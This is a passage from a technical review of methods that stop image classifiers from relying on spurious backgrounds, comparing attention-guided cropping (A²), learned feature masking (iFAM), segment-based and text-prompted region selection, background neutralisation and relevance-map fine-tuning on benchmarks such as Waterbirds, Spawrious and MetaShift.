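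The same intervention raised a late-masking model from 75.5% to 76.8%, a gain of 1.3 points instead of 2.9. A smaller gain is expected if background information leaks into the object's features, because deleting the indoor part from a late feature map leaves traces of it in the cat's and dog's patches. On the X-rays, removing the part that covered the centre of the chest, where tubes often lie, raised iFAM's worst-group score from 65.9 to 67.3 and left the late-masking model at 48.1. But iFAM's average score fell from 92.1 to 90.6, so the removed region also held useful evidence.

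Aniraj and colleagues also tried removing individual patches whose vectors lay unusually far from the prototype of their part. With both interventions, worst-group accuracy on MetaShift reached 83.0%, still below the 88.6% that the four-part model achieved without them.

### What the choice of mask can reveal

iFAM guarantees that the removed patches can't affect the prediction once the mask is fixed. If $S$ is the set of kept patches and $x_S$ their content, the prediction is

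$$\hat{y} = F(x_S,\, S), \qquad S = \sigma(x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the selector and $F$ the predictor. The selector computes $S$ from the whole image, including the lake. If a new background changes the mask, it can change the prediction too, so the model may still rely on the background.

Background information enters the object's features most simply when the selector keeps some of the background, as it did with the indoor scenery. On the CUB birds with changed backgrounds, iFAM's mask and the bird's true outline shared only 64 to 70% of their combined area, depending on the number of parts. Patches at the edge of a bird also contain some background pixels. A learned selector may rely on position as well. Rammohan and colleagues found that iFAM's worst-group accuracy dropped by 18.2 points on birds far from the centre of the image, though this test used very few images.

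A mask can also carry information about the background when it contains no background pixels. Suppose the selector keeps only the head of a bird that stands by a lake and only the tail of a bird that stands in a forest. The predictor can then infer the scene from which part of the bird it receives.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that jointly trained networks do learn such codes. They examined L2X, a method in which a selector picks the pixels that a predictor may use. On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with one selected pixel per image. A single pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have recognized the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. They also proved that the best solution selects at most one input feature when the image determines the label, the training loss penalizes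 every selected feature, and there are no more classes than input features. By the same logic, the position of one kept patch among 196 could encode up to 196 classes.

Their second result is closer to the lake and forest example. When one feature determines which other features are relevant, a selector can use that feature to choose the others and then leave it out of the mask. *Hide&Seek* (2026) studies a related case, in which the label depends only on the range a feature falls into, such as positive or negative.

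iFAM's part-shaping losses make arbitrary codes harder to learn, because the selector has to produce coherent parts that mean the same thing in every image. The version with one part and no shaping losses scored 9.5 points lower on MetaShift, and Aniraj and colleagues take this as evidence that the losses are what improves on earlier selector-predictor methods. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether the remaining masks still carry a code, however. Retraining a classifier on the masked images wouldn't settle it either, since the new classifier could learn the same code.

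Jethani and colleagues offer a better test, EVAL-X. It trains a separate classifier on inputs with randomly chosen features hidden, so that the mask's pattern carries no information about the label, and then tests this classifier on inputs masked by the selector. If accuracy falls sharply, as it should for the single pixels that L2X selects, the original predictor relied on the mask's pattern rather than the content. One could also test for background information in iFAM's masks by placing the same bird on several backgrounds, applying the mask from one scene to all of them, and measuring how much of the remaining change in the prediction disappears.

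## Choosing the crop with one model and classifying it with another

iFAM trains its selector on each dataset, so the selector can learn to keep spurious cues. Rammohan and colleagues avoid this by using a pretrained selector and leaving its weights unchanged. Their method is A², short for "Attending on Attention". It relies on the finding that small self-supervised vision transformers put more of their attention on the object than large ones do, although large ones extract better features. In A², a small model chooses part of the image and a large model classifies it. In the photograph of the cow beside the man with the rein, the crops cover the cow's body and leave out the man, and the classifier answers "cow".

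### How A² works

In the main version, a DINOv2 ViT-S is the selector and a DINOv2 ViT-G is the embedder. The method has six steps:

1. The selector processes the image at 224 × 224 pixels. A² takes the CLS token's attention weights in the last layer and averages them over the heads, which gives a 16 × 16 grid.
2. Interpolation enlarges this grid to the size of the image, so that every pixel has a weight.
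3. A² places a square crop 64 pixels wide where it contains the most attention. It then places a 32-pixel crop where that contains the most attention without overlapping the first.
4. It enlarges both crops to 224 × 224 pixels.
5. The embedder processes each crop separately and returns its final CLS vector.
6. A² joins the two vectors end to end, and a logistic regression predicts the label from the resulting 3,072 numbers.

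Training changes only the logistic regression, which needs class labels but no group labels. If $a(u,v)$ is the attention weight at a pixel, $M$ the width of the image and $s_k$ the width of crop $k$, the crop's corner is

$$(x_k, y_k) = \arg\max_{x,\,y}\; \sum_{u=x}^{x+s_k-1}\;\sum_{v=y}^{y+s_k-1} a(u,v), \qquad 0 \le x, y \le M - s_k,$$

where the search skips positions that overlap an earlier crop. The procedure is greedy: it places the largest crop first and never moves it to make room for a later one.

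For example, a map might have 4 × 4 cells, with weights in per cent. A bird fills the four middle cells, and a boat is in the top right corner.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 14 | 12 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

A crop two cells wide has nine possible positions. The middle one contains 14 + 12 + 13 + 11 = 50% of the attention, and the next best contains 34%, so the first crop covers the bird. If the second crop is one cell wide, it covers the cell on the boat, which has the largest remaining weight at 12%.

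When the first crop already covers the object, extra crops can bring back the background. On one-to-one Spawrious, with ViT-S both choosing and classifying the crops, average accuracy fell from 91.5% with one 64-pixel crop to 86.0% with four. On MetaShift Animals, however, worst-class accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.3%, perhaps because one small crop misses too much of a large animal.

The two standard crops together cover about 10% of the image. A² is a form of early masking, because the embedder never receives the rest of the image. The square crops still include some background around the object, and a new background can change the selector's attention and so move the crops. But the selector never receives the task's labels, so unlike the selector in L2X, it can't learn to encode the class in its choice of region.

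### Combining selectors and embedders

Rammohan and colleagues paired each of four DINOv2 selectors with each of four DINOv2 embedders to test the two roles separately. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with one 64-pixel crop, and the last row gives the results of linear probes on the full image.

| Selector | ViT-S embedder | ViT-B embedder | ViT-L embedder | ViT-G embedder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
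| ViT-S | 80.4% | 90.5% | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| ViT-B | 77.9% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| ViT-L | 67.9% | 75.5% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| ViT-G | 71.7% | 81.6% | 86.4% | 89.9% |
| none (full image) | 72.7% | 84.0% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

ViT-S is the best selector for every embedder. ViT-G reaches a worst-group accuracy of 92.8% on the full image, 94.4% on crops chosen by ViT-S, and 89.9% on crops it chooses itself. A developer who tried cropping only with ViT-G would therefore conclude that cropping lowers worst-group accuracy.

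The embedder matters more than the selector here. Replacing a ViT-S embedder with ViT-G adds 14.0 to 18.2 points, while replacing a ViT-G selector with ViT-S adds 4.5 to 8.9. The ranking of the selectors doesn't exactly follow how much of their attention is on the birds. ViT-L puts slightly more of its attention there than ViT-G does, but it is the worse selector for all four embedders.

A larger embedder isn't always better on the other test sets. These are the results with ViT-S as the selector:

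| Test set | Measure | ViT-S embedder | ViT-B embedder | ViT-L embedder | ViT-G embedder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, one-to-one | average accuracy | 91.0% | 89.5% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | average accuracy | 82.4% | 84.6% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| MetaShift Cat vs. Dog | worst group | 68.3% | 76.2% | 75.5% | 76.6% |
| MetaShift Animals | worst class | 67.0% | 68.2% | 70.3% | 70.8% |

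On crops from one-to-one Spawrious, the smallest embedder is the most accurate. On full images from the same test set, ViT-G beats ViT-S by 87.8% to 80.5%. ViT-G's advantage disappears once the crops remove most of the scene, so it may have come from handling the scene better rather than recognizing the dogs better.

Across five test sets and four embedders, ViT-S was the best selector in 18 of 20 cases and trailed the best by 1.0 and 0.1 points in the other two. Accuracy varied less regularly with size among DINOv3 selectors. With a DINOv2 ViT-G as the embedder, worst-group accuracy averaged over the five test sets was 76.2% for the smallest DINOv3 selector and 73.4% for the largest, which has 6.7 billion parameters, but ViT-L had the lowest average, 72.1%. On one-to-one Spawrious, ViT-B was the best DINOv3 selector, and the smallest model did slightly worse than the largest.

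### Results on five test sets

The table compares A² with linear probes on full images and with DFR, which refits the last layer on images balanced by group. The figures are worst-group accuracies, except on Animals, where they are worst-class accuracies.

| Method | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many | Waterbirds | Cat vs. Dog | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G, full image | 77.7% | 52.4% | 92.8% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
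| A², ViT-S choosing for ViT-G | 79.9% | 64.6% | 95.3% | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| DFR, ViT-G | 89.9% | 73.9% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 76.6% |
| ViT-S, full image | 71.7% | 25.0% | 72.7% | 56.0% | 63.2% |
| A², ViT-S in both roles | 80.2% | 58.1% | 80.4% | 68.3% | 67.0% |
| DFR, ViT-S | 74.9% | 49.9% | 90.4% | 54.5% | 72.0% |
| DFR on A² crops, ViT-S | 88.8% | 64.6% | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |

With ViT-G as the embedder, cropping raises worst-group accuracy on three test sets, but the gain is large only on many-to-many Spawrious (12.2 points). The 2.5-point gain on Waterbirds amounts to about 16 birds in a group of 642. Cropping barely changes worst-group accuracy on Cat vs. Dog (a loss of 0.2 points) and lowers it by 5.1 points on Animals. Average accuracy also rises on the same three test sets, and it falls by at most 1.7 points on Cat vs. Dog and Animals.

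With ViT-S in both roles, cropping helps on all five test sets, including Animals. The small model evidently benefits more from removing the background. The large model handles unfamiliar contexts better, so on Animals, losing most of the picture may hurt it more than removing the background helps. The contexts in Animals also don't necessarily suggest the wrong animal, so there is less for cropping to correct.

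Rammohan and colleagues describe A² as competitive with DFR on the same backbone. This description holds for ViT-S, where A² leads on three of the five test sets, although DFR is 10 points ahead on Waterbirds. With ViT-G, DFR leads on four of the five, by up to 10.0 points. Unlike DFR, A² doesn't use group labels, so it remains useful to developers who don't have them.

DFR did worse than an ordinary probe on Cat vs. Dog, probably because the last layer was refitted on training images that include no indoor dogs or outdoor cats. Balancing the groups in those images leaves the correlation between animal and location intact. Only Waterbirds comes with a validation set, so for the other four test sets Rammohan and colleagues used 80% of the training images for refitting and the rest to choose settings. Cropping still raised ViT-S's score on Cat vs. Dog from 56.0% to 68.3%.

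The two methods also work together. Applying DFR to the crops instead of full images added 13 to 15 points on both versions of Spawrious and on Cat vs. Dog, but less than 1 point on Waterbirds and Animals.

### The zero-shot variant

A² can also work without training on the task. The selector then chooses a single 128-pixel crop, about a third of the image, and an OpenCLIP ViT-L compares the crop with the text "a photo of a ..." for each class. The measures are the same as in the previous table.

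| Selector | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many | Waterbirds | Cat vs. Dog | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (full image) | 82.0% | 82.1% | 46.9% | 88.8% | 58.8% |
| DINOv2, ViT-S | 85.0% | 85.4% | 64.5% | 88.8% | 54.7% |
| DINOv2, ViT-G | 84.4% | 84.9% | 57.6% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B | 75.9% | 76.8% | 58.4% | 87.5% | 59.4% |

Choosing the crop with ViT-S adds 17.6 points on Waterbirds, but the result is still below the 69.2% that a linear probe reaches on the same OpenCLIP model's features of full images. Choosing the crop with ViT-G instead of ViT-S lowers the result by 6.9 points on Waterbirds and by about 1 point or less on three other test sets, but raises it by 2.1 points on Animals. The exact position of the crop seems to matter less when the crop is larger.

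On Cat vs. Dog, OpenCLIP reaches 88.8% without any crop, well above the 76.6% that A² reaches with a trained classifier. Rammohan and colleagues credit the model's strong link between images and the words "cat" and "dog". A zero-shot classifier also has the advantage of not learning from training images in which every cat is indoors.

### What the position and size of the crop contribute

Any crop removes most of the background, so the next table compares the worst-group accuracy of A² with that of other ways of placing the crop. Every method uses ViT-G as the embedder and the same crop sizes within each test set.

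| Position of the crop | Spawrious, one-to-one | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Full image, no crop | 77.7% | 92.8% |
| Random | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| Centre of the image | 43.5% | 86.3% |
| Chosen with GradCAM | 49.2% | 62.9% |
| ViT-G attention | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| ViT-S attention | 79.9% | 94.4% |
| Centre of the annotated box | not available | 93.8% |

If a trained classifier relies on the lake, GradCAM will place the crop there, which probably explains GradCAM's low score. The attention map of a frozen DINOv2 model avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the task's training set.

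A crop centred on the annotated box did no better than one that ViT-S chose. The difference of 0.6 points is about four birds, so on Waterbirds the small model's attention places the crop about as well as a human annotation does. The result with the annotated box isn't an upper limit for cropping in general, because a 64-pixel square centred on the box can cut off a large bird's head or include much of the scene around a small one.

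Cropping also enlarges the object, which may help by itself. Rammohan and colleagues tested ViT-S on full images enlarged from 224 to 518 pixels. The interpolation adds no detail, but the model divides the enlarged image into 1,369 patches instead of 256.

| Input to ViT-S | Waterbirds, worst group | Cat vs. Dog, worst group | Animals, worst class | Spawrious, one-to-one, average | Spawrious, many-to-many, average |
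|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, 224 pixels | 72.7% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 80.5% | 66.6% |
| Full image, 518 pixels | 81.6% | 60.9% | 68.3% | 86.2% | 72.6% |
| A² crops | 80.4% | 68.3% | 67.0% | 91.0% | 82.4% |

On Waterbirds and Animals, enlarging the whole picture worked slightly better than cropping, so the small model's gains from A² on these two test sets are weak evidence that removing the background helped. Cropping did clearly better on the other three test sets.

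For ViT-G, the evidence on enlargement is mixed. When the Waterbirds crop stayed close to its original size, worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, about the same as for the full image, and enlarging the crop raised it to 94.4%. But the embedder reached 94.9% when it received only the 21 patches with the highest attention, at their original size and position, so removing the background can also help without enlargement. Selecting separate patches worked about as well as square crops on four test sets, but on many-to-many Spawrious it scored 50.9%, compared with 64.6% for square crops. Rammohan and colleagues suspect that individual patches are more likely to fall on artifacts or unconnected regions.

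The crop size matters too. With one attention-guided crop on Waterbirds, ViT-G reached 89.9% at a width of 32 pixels, 94.4% at 64 and 93.8% at 128.

### Central placement in Waterbirds

Because most birds in Waterbirds are near the middle of the picture, a fixed 128-pixel crop from the centre reaches 94.9% with ViT-G without an attention map. A² with two crops reaches 95.3%, a difference of about three birds in a group of 642. An attention-guided crop of the same width as the fixed crop reaches 93.8%, which is slightly worse. The centre crop in the table of crop positions did worse because it was only 64 pixels wide.

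Centre bias is common in image datasets. *Corner Cases* (2025) attributes it to photographers, who tend to put their subject in the middle. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) compared zoomed crops around nine points of each image, and the centre gave the highest attainable accuracy in all six datasets. The paper warns that a model could improve on some of these datasets just by zooming in on the centre.

Waterbirds is thus a poor test of whether a selector can find the object, and Spawrious is a better one. With ViT-G as the embedder, a centre crop averages 72.6% accuracy on the one-to-one version of Spawrious and 61.4% on the many-to-many version, while A² averages 89.2% and 86.0%. On Cat vs. Dog, A² leads the centre crop by only 1.8 points in worst-group accuracy, and on Animals the centre crop leads by 1.6 points in worst-class accuracy.

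To test the methods on off-centre birds, Rammohan and colleagues sorted the 5,794 test images by the bird's distance from the centre. They compared a centre crop, A² and iFAM on the images with the most and least centred birds. A² and the centre crop used ViT-S throughout, while iFAM used ViT-B and eight parts.

| Test images | Number | Centre crop | A² | iFAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most central 1% | 58 | 86.7% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
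| Most central 5% | 290 | 85.8% | 74.1% | 100.0% |
| Most central 10% | 580 | 84.5% | 78.0% | 96.6% |
| Least central 10% | 580 | 78.4% | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| Least central 5% | 290 | 75.6% | 87.8% | 92.7% |
| Least central 1% | 58 | 63.6% | 72.7% | 81.8% |

From the most central 1% of birds to the least central 1%, worst-group accuracy falls by 18.2 points for iFAM and 10.6 points for A². Rammohan and colleagues infer that iFAM learned to rely on the central position. But iFAM has the higher accuracy in every row, including the one for the least central birds, so it would still be the better of the two tested models for a developer who expected off-centre birds.

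The 1% and 5% subsets are also too small to support strong conclusions, since some groups in them have fewer than 20 images. The iFAM results for the least central 1% are also inconsistent. The reported average accuracy of 98.3% means one error in 58 images, but the worst-group accuracy of 81.8% requires at least two errors.

On the 10% subsets, which are more reliable, iFAM loses 4.3 points and the centre crop loses 6.1, while A² gains 6.6. This supports the view that A² doesn't depend on central placement and that iFAM does slightly. Birds far from the centre may also differ in other ways, such as size, so their position may not explain all of the change.

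*AIM*, which trains a convolutional network to mask its own feature maps, tests position differently, by cropping the photographs in CUB so that the birds are at the edge of the picture. This covers many more images, but it also cuts off parts of some birds. The network with masks reached 79.3% accuracy on these crops and the one without masks 77.0%. Both did worse than on ordinary centred crops.

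### A² and iFAM on the same test sets

Rammohan and colleagues retrained iFAM on all five test sets with four and eight parts. Their main comparison is with A² using ViT-G, which has about 13 times as many parameters as iFAM's ViT-B. The next table therefore adds A² with a ViT-B embedder where results exist.

| Test set | Measure | iFAM, 4 parts | iFAM, 8 parts | A², ViT-B embedder | A², ViT-G embedder |
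|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, one-to-one | worst group | 80.6% | 76.1% | – | 79.9% |
| | average | 92.0% | 91.2% | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | worst group | 71.4% | 72.4% | – | 64.6% |
| | average | 86.1% | 86.0% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| Waterbirds | worst group | 96.0% | 96.1% | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| MetaShift Cat vs. Dog | worst group | 72.1% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| | average | 78.3% | 81.1% | – | 77.3% |
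| MetaShift Animals | worst class | 68.8% | 63.5% | 68.2% | 70.8% |
| | average | 86.6% | 88.2% | – | 88.9% |

iFAM has the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and both versions of Spawrious, while A² with a ViT-G embedder has the highest on the two MetaShift tasks. With a ViT-B embedder, A² keeps its lead only on Cat vs. Dog.

The two methods also differ in training, since iFAM fine-tunes its predictor on each dataset while A² trains only a logistic regression. Aniraj and colleagues run iFAM on 518-pixel images for Waterbirds, whereas A² starts from 224-pixel images. Picking the better number of parts after seeing the test results also inflates iFAM's scores, since no single setting is best everywhere.

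Rammohan and colleagues state that A² beats trained attention when the shift between training and test data is stronger, but their results only partly support this. Spawrious has some of the strongest shifts of the five datasets, because Lynch and colleagues place the test dogs in scenes that were paired with other breeds in training. iFAM leads there, by 7.8 points on the many-to-many version.

The claim rests on the two MetaShift tasks, and an ordinary ViT-G probe on the full image does better than A² on both. The results show that iFAM handles these tasks less well than A², but not that cropping with frozen attention is a good solution for them. On Cat vs. Dog, though, iFAM with eight parts has higher average accuracy than A² (81.1% against 77.3%).

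The retrained iFAM scores far below the 88.6% that Aniraj and colleagues report for their own Cat vs. Dog test, probably because the test images differ. Their test images are all indoors, which is consistent with a split described in *HSFM* (2026). That split has 611 cats on sofas and beds and 512 dogs with benches and bikes for training, and 201 cats and 259 dogs with shelves for testing. An indoor background could mislead a classifier only about the dogs in that test, whereas the backgrounds in Rammohan and colleagues' split are misleading for both animals. *MetaShift* (2022), which introduced the collection, describes a third version in which a minority of the training cats are outdoors and a minority of the dogs are indoors.

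Both papers use the same Waterbirds test images. The retrained iFAM reached 96.1% on them and the original reached 97.0%, so the retraining seems to have worked.

### Taking the crop from an earlier layer of the large model

In large models, attention is most concentrated on the object some layers before the last, so ViT-G might not need a separate model to choose the crop if A² used the attention map from one of those layers. Rammohan and colleagues chose the layer with the most attention inside the bounding boxes of the ImageNet validation images and used it for all five test sets.

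In most cases this improved on the last layer. Over all the selectors whose best layer wasn't the last one, it raised worst-group or worst-class accuracy in 40 of 60 cases and lowered it in 19. The largest MAE model gained more than 20 points on Waterbirds and Animals. These are the results for DINOv2 with ViT-G as the embedder:

| Selector | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many | Waterbirds | Cat vs. Dog | Animals |
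|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G, layer 33 of 39 | 76.4% | 67.9% | 95.0% | 77.8% | 67.0% |
| ViT-S, last layer | 80.1% | 64.7% | 95.3% | 76.6% | 70.8% |

ViT-S is the better selector on three of the five test sets. Over five model families, the smallest model was the better selector in 16 of 25 cases, by 1.0 point on average. If both options were equally good, chance would produce a result of 16 or more about 11% of the time. Much of the large models' weakness as selectors thus comes from using their last layer. However, finding a better layer requires images with annotated boxes, and ViT-S doesn't need this step.

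### Computing cost

The small selector adds little computation. Rammohan and colleagues measured the computation per image on one A100 graphics processor, processing one image at a time.

| Method | Billion operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-G, full image at 224 pixels | 304 | 54 ms |
| A² with one crop, ViT-G | 311 | 98 ms |
| A² with two crops, ViT-G | 615 | 153 ms |
| ViT-G, full image at 518 pixels | 1,790 | 251 ms |
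| ViT-S, full image at 224 pixels | 6.2 | 5 ms |
| A² with two crops, ViT-S | 19 | 53 ms |
| ViT-S, full image at 518 pixels | 47 | 11 ms |

Each crop needs its own pass through the embedder, so the standard version of A² takes twice as many operations as a probe on the full image. The running time grows even more. A single crop adds only 2% to the operations of ViT-G but 44 ms to the time. ViT-S takes about 5 ms, so most of the delay probably comes from searching for the crop. With ViT-S in both roles, A² needs fewer operations than processing the enlarged full image but is nearly five times slower.

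Aniraj and colleagues estimate that iFAM needs about a twenty-seventh of the operations that A² uses with ViT-G and two crops on a 224-pixel image. But training iFAM takes about three hours on eight A100 processors for Waterbirds and 11 minutes for their MetaShift task. For a new dataset, A² only has to embed the training crops once and fit a logistic regression.

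## Other ways to make a model use the object

A² leaves the classifying model unchanged and controls only its input. Other methods change the pixels the model receives, the attention inside it, or the feature vector it returns. Depending on the method, a developer has to supply object outlines, text that names the object, a description of the spurious cue, or group labels.

### Encoding each segment separately

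Rubinstein and colleagues tested CounterAnimal with a method they call OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks). It needs no training and works in four steps:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into segments, such as a bird, a tree and a lake. It doesn't need to know the classes.
2. For each segment, OCCAM fills the rest of the image with grey, crops the picture to the segment and enlarges the crop.
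3. CLIP encodes and classifies each of these pictures separately.
4. A scoring rule picks the segment that most likely shows the foreground object, and OCCAM returns CLIP's answer for that segment.

This is a form of early masking, and it requires no knowledge of the bias. The fourth step is the hard one, and Rubinstein and colleagues compare two rules for it. The label-free rule runs five CLIP models on each segment $m$ and averages the entropy $H$ of their predictions $p_k$:

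$$g(m) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H\big[p_k(m)\big].$$

The entropy is low when the models are confident, which suggests that the segment shows something they recognize. The other rule picks the segment where CLIP's probability for the correct label is highest. This rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct label. Rubinstein and colleagues include it to estimate how well OCCAM could work if it always found the object.

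The table gives their results for a CLIP ViT-L. The figures for Waterbirds and UrbanCars are worst-group accuracies. ImageNet-D consists of computer-generated images, and the figures for it cover only the subset with varied backgrounds.

| Input to CLIP | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-D | ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 83.6% | 87.2% | 17.6% | 91.9% |
| Segment chosen without the label | 86.8% | 95.2% | 60.4% | 88.6% |
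| Segment chosen with the true label | 96.0% | 100.0% | 68.0% | 95.2% |

OCCAM's scores in the paper's main comparison with other methods, including the 100% on UrbanCars, all use the true label. Without it, OCCAM gains 3.2 points on Waterbirds instead of 12.4, and on ImageNet-9 it scores lower than CLIP does on the full image. The improvement on ImageNet-D remains large, although the paper gives CLIP's score as 17.6% in one table and 23.5% in another.

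The true-label rule may also overstate what a perfect choice of segment would achieve. With two classes, OCCAM under this rule gets an image wrong only if CLIP misclassifies every segment. If CLIP guessed at random on each of five segments, at least one guess would be right in 31 of 32 images. A waterbird image would count as correct even if CLIP labeled only a patch of lake "waterbird". Such cases may be rare, because Rubinstein and colleagues report that the rule's results are very close to those from classifying the true foreground object.

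On ImageNet photographs, the two rules were almost equally good at telling foreground from background segments, with areas under the ROC curve of 89.6 without the label and 90.1 with it. On Waterbirds, however, the resulting accuracies differ by 9.2 points. This suggests that the true-label rule does sometimes pick background segments by mistake. CLIP tends to give those segments the right label, so the mistakes have little effect on accuracy.

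Accuracy also depends on the quality of the segments. With masks from FT-Dinosaur, a network that learns to separate objects without being given their outlines, the label-free rule reached 83.8% on Waterbirds, no better than with the full image. Marking the object for AlphaCLIP instead of removing the background also worked less well, reaching 84.7% with the label-free rule and 89.1% with the true label.

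### Choosing a region with a text prompt

A developer usually knows what the classes have in common and can describe it in text. *Think Twice* (Lu, Pan and Wang, 2025) uses such a text to choose the image region in test-time reasoning (TTR), a method for CLIP. After CLIP processes the whole image, TTR reduces each resulting patch vector to three numbers with principal component analysis and sorts the patches into three clusters. The analysis uses a queue of images, 28 for Waterbirds.

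Each cluster then serves as a mask for the original image. CLIP compares the masked images with a general text such as "a photo of a bird", and TTR keeps the cluster whose masked image best matches the text. CLIP then classifies this part of the image with the usual class texts. The patch vectors may already contain background information, but TTR uses them only to choose the region.

TTR needs no outlines, group labels or description of the spurious cue, but its general text has to separate the object from that cue. For cats and dogs, *Think Twice* uses "a photo of a pet", which excludes a sofa. But for collapsed lungs it uses "An X-ray of a lung", which fits a lung with a chest tube across it as well as it fits one without.

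The table gives worst-group accuracies for two sizes of CLIP, a ViT-B with patches of 32 × 32 pixels and a ViT-H with patches of 14 × 14 pixels.

| Test set | ViT-B, full image | ViT-B, TTR | ViT-H, full image | ViT-H, TTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.7% | 61.8% | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| CelebA | 78.9% | 81.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 88.6% | 90.2% | 81.7% | 89.5% |
| UrbanCars | 16.8% | 22.8% | 6.8% | 58.8% |

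On UrbanCars, TTR adds 52.0 points with the large model and 6.0 with the small one. The small model's clusters often failed to separate the car from objects such as stop signs. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the small model's weaker representations and larger patches. The result is compatible with the finding that small self-supervised models localize better, because CLIP models didn't follow that pattern and TTR clusters patch vectors instead of using attention.

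The low starting values on UrbanCars are probably due largely to the class texts. "A photo of an urban car" can mean a type of car or any car on a city street, so it isn't unreasonable to answer based on the street. Sarridis and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by naming types of car.

Rammohan and colleagues ran TTR with an OpenCLIP ViT-L on their five test sets. TTR beat zero-shot A² on Waterbirds (76.9% against 64.5%) but not on the other four. On three of those four, it did worse than the same model given the full image.

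TTR also takes longer than ordinary zero-shot classification. About three quarters of the extra time goes to the additional encoder pass that fills the queue, and the rest goes to the analysis and clustering.

### Altering the background until it favours no class

Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, keep a background in the picture but change its pixels. They first checked how closely CLIP's predictions follow the background by masking out the target (the bird in Waterbirds, the hair in CelebA) and comparing the rest of the image's similarity to each class text. The more similar the masked image was to one class text than to the other, the more the full image tended to be as well.

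To remove this preference, SegDebias finds the object with a detector that takes a text such as "Photo of a bird", and a segmentation model then traces the outline. Let $x_b$ be the image without the object, $f$ CLIP's image encoder and $t_i$ the text vector of class $i$. The method searches for a change $\delta$ to the background pixels that minimizes

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos\big(f(x_b+\delta),\, t_i\big) - \cos\big(f(x_b+\delta),\, t_j\big)\Big]^2 .$$

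The method stops searching when the background is almost equally similar to all class texts, then pastes the object back in and uses CLIP to classify the result. The search takes less than 70 milliseconds on average. A developer has to name the object but doesn't need to know what the bias is.

With a CLIP ViT-L, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA. An exact outline can separate the hair from the face in CelebA, where cropping can't remove the spurious cue. With two smaller CLIP models, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by about 9 to 11 points, while average accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points.

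Wu and Cai also classified the same birds with other fillings for the background:

| Input to CLIP | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Bird alone, background masked | 56.5% | 88.9% |
| Bird with the background filled with noise | 33.9% | 60.2% |
| Bird pasted onto a random noisy background | 64.3% | 86.2% |
| SegDebias | 71.6% | 88.2% |

With the background masked, CLIP still misclassifies 43.5% of the worst group, and the scenery can't have caused those errors. SegDebias adds another 15.1 points of worst-group accuracy while average accuracy falls slightly, which suggests that part of its benefit comes from correcting a general bias toward one class. An empty background may also resemble one class text more than the other, and the search would correct that bias too. The two noisy versions differ by 30 points, so CLIP's predictions depend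 heavily on how the background is filled.

The altered background is neutral only when CLIP processes it alone. In the final step, CLIP processes the bird and the background together, and the formula does not ensure that the background has no effect on the combined vector.

Published scores can't show whether OCCAM or SegDebias works better. Both papers test OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L on Waterbirds, but the model's worst-group accuracy on full images is 83.6% in one and 45.3% in the other. This gap is larger than the gain from either method, and may be due to different class texts or scoring procedures.

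### Training relevance maps to match the object

A second group of methods leaves the image intact and trains the network to depend less on the background. Most of them use a relevance map, which estimates how much each patch contributed to a prediction. It also accounts for how the patches affect the score of the predicted class, which a raw attention map does not.

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned ViTs directly on these maps. If $R$ is the relevance map and $S$ a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, two losses push relevance off the background and onto the object:

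$$\mathcal{L}_{bg} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(R \odot (1-S),\, 0\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{fg} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(R \odot S,\, 1\big).$$

MSE is the mean squared error. A third loss raises the model's confidence in the class it already predicts, so that fine-tuning doesn't destroy what the model has learned. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\big(2\,\mathcal{L}_{bg} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{fg}\big) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{cls}.$$

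The weight on $\mathcal{L}_{fg}$ is small because this loss pushes relevance to be equal everywhere on the object, and a model should be able to rely on distinctive parts. Chefer and colleagues needed only 1,500 training images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. Outlines from an unsupervised method worked about as well as hand-drawn ones.

With hand-drawn outlines, average accuracy across seven models rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs on which standard models fail, and by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It fell by 0.8 points on ordinary ImageNet images. On sketches, which often have no background, it rose by only 0.9 points. This small gain fits the idea that the models had become less dependent on backgrounds, though sketches differ from photographs in many other ways.

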